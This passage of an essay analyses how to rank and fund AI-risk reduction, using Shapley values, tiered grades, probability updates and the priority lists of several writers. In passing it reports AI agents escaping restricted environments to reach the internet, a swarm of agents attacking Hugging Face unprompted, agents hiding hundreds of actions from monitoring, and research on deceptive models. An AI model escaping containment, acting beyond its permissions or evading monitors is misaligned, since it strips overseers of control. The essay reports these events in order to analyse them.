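All these tests treat the candidates as separate, but some candidates reduce risk very little on their own. Suppose the baseline risk is 20%. Technology for verifying an AI treaty would lower it only to 19% if no government had agreed to anything, and an agreement that nobody could verify would lower it only to 18%. Both together would lower it to 6%, which is less than the 8% that would remain with an alignment method alone.

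On its own, the method removes 12 points, the agreement 2 and verification 1. But the agreement and verification together remove 14 points, more than the method does. Ranking the developments one at a time is therefore misleading, and more judges and better intervals would only make everyone more confident in that order.

Dividing the 14 points between the two is surprisingly difficult, because the credit depends on which comes first.

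| Order | Credit to verification | Credit to agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, then agreement | 1 | 13 |
| Agreement, then verification | 12 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6.5 | 7.5 |

A contributor's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of the contributors. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends it over the usual method of asking what would be lost if one contributor were missing. The usual method gives verification 12 points and agreement 13, a total of 25 points of credit for a 14-point reduction. It can also give too little credit. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so the world would still have had it if one of them had been missing, and the usual method gives neither any credit. Shapley values always add up to the total, so each man gets half.

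The values still depend on who counts as a contributor, so this method also has the problem of splitting entries. In one of Sempere's examples, an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten necessary organisations. Similarly, if American and Chinese agreement to the treaty are separate entries, and neither does anything without the other, verification's share falls from 6.5 points to 4.7.

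Sempere argues that people should choose projects by their Shapley value, because people who each try to maximise what would be lost without them can all end up in one joint project when separate projects would do more good. This makes sense while everyone is still deciding. But if governments have already signed the agreement, verification will cut the risk from 18% to 6%, and a funder should credit it with all 12 percentage points.

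For most rankings, it is simpler to enter the combination as a candidate. Judges then have to estimate its chance of happening, and multiplying the separate chances can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose verification has a 30% chance and agreement a 10% chance. If they were independent, the chance of both would be 3%. But if governments almost never agree without verification, it might be 9%, which triples the expected contribution from 0.42 points to 1.26. Ten candidates have over a thousand combinations, including 45 pairs, so judges can't consider them all, but each judge can name the two or three they think matter most.

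### What to publish

Most of these estimates are too imprecise to support a numbered list. Tiers usually represent the evidence better because they group candidates that it can't separate. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) show a principled way to set tiers. They graded 97 large American employers by racial bias, using an experiment in which researchers sent out about 84,000 fictitious job applications.

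Their method starts from how much worse it is to put two firms in the wrong order than it is good to put them in the right one. If a correct order earns λ and a wrong one costs 1, it pays to rank a pair only when:

probability that the order is right > 1 ÷ (1 + λ)

They set λ at ¼, so a mistake counts four times as much as a correct order and the threshold is 80%. This produced four grades, with about 5% of all pairs expected to be in the wrong order. The eight judges' 83% would be just enough to separate the two candidates. For someone who thinks a mistake counts 19 times as much, the threshold is 95% and the two candidates belong in the same grade.

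The boundaries between tiers are partly artificial. Suppose three candidates score 2, 1 and 0, and each score has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The first has a 92% chance of being better than the third, so they should be in different tiers. But each candidate has only a 76% chance of being better than the next one down, so the first ties with the second and the second ties with the third. Kline and colleagues resolve this by choosing the set of grades with the lowest expected loss overall, so a candidate's tier can depend on which other candidates are on the list.

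Publishing intervals and the assumptions that would reverse the order makes up for some of this. A published ranking of the halt, the method and the audits by expected contribution could put the method and the audits in one tier and the halt below them. Changing one estimate at a time within its range gives contributions of 0.6 to 3.6 points for the method, 0.5 to 2.5 for the audits and 0.1 to 0.8 for the halt. The most useful information to include would be that the audits overtake the method if the method's chance of coming about is below 12.5%. A reader who knows something about alignment research could then disagree with the order without redoing the survey.

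One objection to tiers is that a funder with money for only one project still has to choose within a tier. The Swiss National Science Foundation faced this problem with research grants, and Heyard and colleagues suggest giving each proposal a range of ranks and holding a lottery among those whose range crosses the funding line. In one medical panel with money for seven fellowships, this method would have funded the top five of 14 proposals, rejected the bottom five and drawn two of the remaining four by lot.

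The lottery is fair, but someone still has to choose how wide the ranges are. The ranges were 50% intervals, which the researchers call "a political choice" made to keep the lottery groups small. Wider intervals would have meant deciding more proposals by lottery.

Grouping candidates into tiers does lose information, as the objection says. If a funder must choose immediately between two candidates that cost the same, picking an 83% favourite is better than tossing a coin. The underlying estimates should therefore appear beside the tiers, as they do in the employers' report card. But a funder choosing within a tier can often do better than follow a 2-point lead by considering which project is cheaper, has milder side effects, or would show soonest whether it was working.

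## Revising a ranking and using it to set priorities

A ranking that passes every test of stability can still go out of date as deadlines pass, shortages move from one thing to another, and some of the ranked developments partly happen. All three have affected the list Aorou posted in September 2022.

The one recorded answer ranked widespread agreement by 2025 first, but there is little sign that this happened. In 2026 Todd still thought most people treated AI as an ordinary technology. He estimated that thousands of people worked full-time on making AI safer, while more than 100,000 worked on speeding it up.

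Deleting an expired entry could mean losing a good idea, so it is usually better to give it a new deadline and estimate it again. Suppose that in 2022 somebody gave agreement a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 and a 40% chance by the end of 2030. If 2025 passes without it, the chance of getting it by 2030 becomes:

(0.40 − 0.15) ÷ (1 − 0.15) = 29%

The chance has fallen by 11 points even though nothing surprising has happened. An agreement in 2030 would also leave less time to use it, so the residual risk should probably go up.

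A development can move up the ranking as AI advances. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anyone who ranked a slowdown low in 2023 for his reason should now rank it higher.

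Aorou also assumed that the field was short of talent, not money, and left out gifts of $10 million. The assumption about talent has held up fairly well. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more exciting research directions than people to work on them. But some of the missing talent was already at AI companies, doing other work. In late 2026 Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and similar work and planned to move over 100 more, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

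The second half looks worse. Dickens mentions that a project to test messages about AI risk was moving slowly for lack of funds. He also points out that campaigners can hire professional lobbyists, and lawyers to draft bills, even if those people don't share their worries. A gift of $10 million now deserves a place on the list, although its rank would depend on what it funded.

### Company heads agree to slow down

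In his September 2026 essay, Amodei linked his plan to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from July. He wanted companies to start by giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Democratic countries would then coordinate on limits, followed by some coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

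The heads of four companies accepted that development should be slower or more careful, but this does not meet the entry on Aorou's list, which required nearly all AI scientists to agree about the danger. The four may not even have meant the same thing, since Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

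The episode tests the reasoning behind the recorded answer, that time pressure comes from disagreement about the risk. The companies' leaders had largely agreed, but the governments had not. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. People who accepted the danger also disagreed about the remedy. US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

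So far this fits the warning in the answer that persuading prominent people achieves little unless they include the people who set government priorities. It is much less informative about what would happen if governments did agree.

The agreement led to an incident hotline between the United States and China, and to a voluntary White House accord that recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. But the blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Karpf (2026) questions in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should set its own pace, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

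A forecaster might reasonably treat the agreement as bad news, given Amodei's reasons for changing his mind. He says that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. A campaigner can still count the agreement as progress. The ranking needs narrower entries in place of the old one, such as "the American and Chinese governments agree to enforce limits by 2030", and judges should estimate them knowing that the companies' leaders have already spoken.

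### Companies pause for days and weeks

In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

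That pause was useful, but it didn't settle whether OpenAI was secure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

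Anthropic's delay was longer and more limited. It moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company is also testing a 14-day wait before using a new leading model to improve the next one, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. According to Diario TI, he presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

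Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. Accepting a delay that doesn't worry investors is weak evidence that a company would accept one that made it lose its lead.

The earlier example gave a verified global halt a 2% chance, or odds of 2:98. If short company pauses are twice as likely in worlds heading for a halt as in other worlds, they raise the odds to 4:98, a chance of about 3.9%. If Trump's rejection of a slowdown is half as likely in worlds heading for a halt, it brings the odds back to 2:98, assuming the two pieces of evidence are independent within each kind of world. Even at 3.9%, the halt would contribute only about 0.6 points and would still rank last.

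The effect of a full halt is harder to learn from these events. Nobody can observe how far the risk fell, and even knowing that would not be enough. Suppose a six-week delay reduced the risk by one percentage point. At a steady rate, a year's delay would reduce it by about nine points. But a year might still reduce it by only one point if the whole benefit came from repairing security flaws, or by far more than nine if alignment research takes months to produce anything. A company that pauses alone also lets its rivals catch up, which a global halt would prevent, so the effect of one can't simply be scaled up to estimate the other.

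### Machines do some alignment research

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that look for ways to make other AI systems behave better. An agent reads the literature, proposes a training method, trains a small model with it for about 30 minutes and sends the result to a separate evaluator. It keeps trying for up to 48 hours. The researchers tested this on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and following disguised harmful requests.

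For each failure, the agents' best method improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. Anthropic says that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. The 28 researchers had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and up to eight hours each to develop an idea.

This comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not see their results and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so the optimizer's curse biases it upward. Even so, the agents' cost is impressively low. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960, not counting the chips for training the models. One human working for eight hours at $150 an hour costs $1,200.

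The paper now has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The new title is better because the agents relied on tests that people had already designed. Most of the experiments also used models much smaller than those of leading companies. In one trial closer to real use, an agent used only about 2,400 examples to train an unfinished version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, bringing the model's scores close to those of the released version. But the researchers measured only the ten failures and warn against applying the result to alignment as a whole.

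*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason to take that warning seriously. Important parts of alignment research are vague and hard to check. Even without sabotage, AI agents doing this work may make systematic mistakes that neither they nor people notice, and everyone may become confident that a dangerous system is safe. The August results don't contradict this argument, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems with measurable answers.

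Both papers should affect the estimates for an alignment method. In the earlier example, its expected contribution was 1.8 points. Somebody might raise its chance of coming about from 15% to 18%, because research has become cheaper, but also raise the remaining risk from 8% to 10%, because a method that machines developed might contain hidden mistakes. With the baseline still at 20%, the contribution is 0.18 × 10, which is still 1.8 points, so the method keeps its place in the ranking.

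### Three lists of priorities

Someone who has updated a ranking still has to decide what to work on. Todd, Dickens and Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk and used to run a large grantmaking organisation, have each turned similar judgments into a list of priorities.

Todd looks for neglected work that makes sense from many points of view, and he lists eleven priorities. The list starts with alignment research and ways of controlling misaligned AI, followed by outside testing, tracking computing power, agreed red lines with an emergency off-switch, and preparations for an international slowdown. It also includes defences against engineered pandemics, which he considers unusually tractable, and questions about life after human-level AI, which he thinks only tens of people work on.

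His last priority is to improve the list. He thinks every intervention could easily make things worse, and that anyone confident of being helpful is wrong. A weakness of his criterion is that it counts against any contentious measure, however well it would work. He partly avoids this by recommending preparation for a slowdown, which is less contentious than demanding one today.

Dickens looks mainly for neglected work that could pay off within a few years. Rethink Priorities' summary of his work gives figures of 34 areas and 77 organisations, but he says he reviewed only two areas: advocacy about extinction risk, and making advanced AI go well for animals. His top four ideas, in no particular order, are talking to policymakers, writing legislation, persuading companies to train AI to be friendlier to animals, and planning for animal welfare after AI transforms society.

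He chose advocacy over research because far less money goes into it, and cites an estimate that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. He acknowledges that he had three months and no background in policy, and that he spent only an hour on some large topics. Some people he respects believe that advocacy backfires by default, and he doesn't understand why. He also thinks one or two of the ideas he left out of his top four probably belong there, but he can't tell which. He wrote before the November 2026 congressional elections, which he thought might make Congress friendlier to regulation, so that assumption already needs checking.

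In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Karnofsky distinguishes a plan from a playbook. A plan suits a situation where failure is nearly certain unless several particular things go right. He thinks humanity has a reasonable chance even if the safety field hardly grows, so he prefers a playbook, a set of "plays" that each help a little if they go fairly well and a lot if they go very well.

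| Play | Modest success | Big success | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | One convincing demonstration of a deceptive AI strengthens the case for safety standards | A cheap method works even on AI far more capable than people | AI may outgrow its supervisors too quickly |
| Standards and monitoring | Leading companies adopt an imperfect voluntary standard | Governments adopt it and the United States enforces it abroad | Companies can game it, and careful ones may fall behind |
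| A successful, careful AI company | It pays for safety work and sets an example | It uses a lead of several months for automated safety research | It is hard to know whether to trust its leaders |
| Information security | A few skilled people make powerful AI hard for a state to steal | Nothing he considers likely | Some people think protection is hopeless |

He calls the third play the trickiest. He also discloses that his wife is president of Anthropic and owns shares in both it and OpenAI. The events of 2026 are a small test of the second play. He expected that once a few leading companies had accepted a standard, others would look odd if they refused. OpenAI did quickly match Anthropic's promise about evaluators, and the complaints about incomplete access describe the kind of weakness he predicted.

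The lists reflect less disagreement than they seem to. Dickens omits alignment research because other people already fund it and understand it better, whereas Todd and Karnofsky include it because they think it still needs far more work.

### Why the best candidate may not deserve the next dollar

Dickens believes that a moratorium on the most advanced AI would do the most to prevent extinction. But he doesn't put pushing for an international treaty among his top projects, because he doesn't know how to do it. These views are consistent because a development can be worth more than any other even if an extra $10,000 would do almost nothing to bring it about.

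Money usually does less as an area fills up, because the best projects get funded first. Dickens suggests that its value may fall in proportion to what people already spend. This is what happens when every doubling of spending brings the same benefit:

value of the next dollar = k ÷ current spending

Here k is the benefit of a doubling divided by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Suppose the world spends $200 million a year on alignment research and $20 million on advocacy. Doubling the research would lower the risk by 2 percentage points, and doubling the advocacy would lower it by 0.6. Research is the more important area, but another $1 million would lower the risk by about 0.043 points if spent on advocacy, about three times the 0.014 points if spent on research.

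A funder with $10 million should therefore give all of it to advocacy. A funder with $100 million should give the first $40 million to advocacy, after which the two areas are equally good, and split the rest between them. In total, about $54 million would go to advocacy and $46 million to research.

An area's neglect only suggests that more money would help, since people may neglect it because nothing works there. If doubling the advocacy would lower the risk by just 0.2 points, the next dollar would do equally well in either area. And if advocacy backfires, as Dickens's friends fear, it is good that it gets so little money.

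For someone choosing a career, ability can matter more than how important or neglected the work is. Suppose an average person's year is worth 3 units in research and 2 in advocacy. Someone who would be an average researcher but twice as good as the average advocate would contribute 3 units in research and 4 in advocacy, and so should choose advocacy. Karnofsky thinks personal fit is a reasonable way for most people to choose among his plays. That works when the plays are roughly equal in value. If one were fifty times as valuable as another, even someone who would be mediocre at it should probably choose it.

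### When to spread effort and when to concentrate it

Uncertainty is a weaker reason to spread money across projects than it seems. Suppose a small donor expects to lower the risk by 0.010 points by giving everything to one project, or by 0.008 points by giving everything to another. Splitting the money evenly makes the donor less likely to achieve nothing, but the expected reduction falls to 0.009 points.

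Spreading money across projects makes more sense when the funder can learn from the results. Karnofsky suggests trying several approaches and doing more of what works. Nobody can watch the risk of extinction fall, but a funder can see whether a bill passes or whether hired hackers manage to steal a model. Spreading also makes more sense for donors who can't tell good projects from ordinary ones. Dickens imagines ten categories of safety work, each worth 1 unit, and supposes that LessWrong makes all of them 20% better. Supporting the site is then worth 2 units, while well-directed policy work is worth 5. A donor who can recognise well-directed policy work should therefore fund it, but one who would end up funding average work, worth 1 unit, should support the site instead.

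People who think most partial successes would still end in disaster make the strongest case for concentrating effort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* urges American national security officials to build the ability to halt dangerous AI and prepare for international agreements, because its authors consider every other course unacceptable. If they are right, effort spread across modest improvements to those other courses may be mostly wasted.

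Karnofsky would want a plan in this situation. Suppose a halt needs willing governments, reliable inspections and a way to shut down hidden chips, and that these have independent chances of 10%, 90% and 90%. The chance of getting all three is 8.1%. Raising the chance of willing governments to 20% would double the overall chance to 16.2%, while making inspections certain would raise it only to 9%, so nearly all the effort should go into persuading governments.

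Concentrating on the weakest link requires knowing which link is weakest, and that can change. Someone who had spent four years persuading only the heads of AI companies would have needed to turn to governments in September 2026, and would have benefited from already knowing a few officials.
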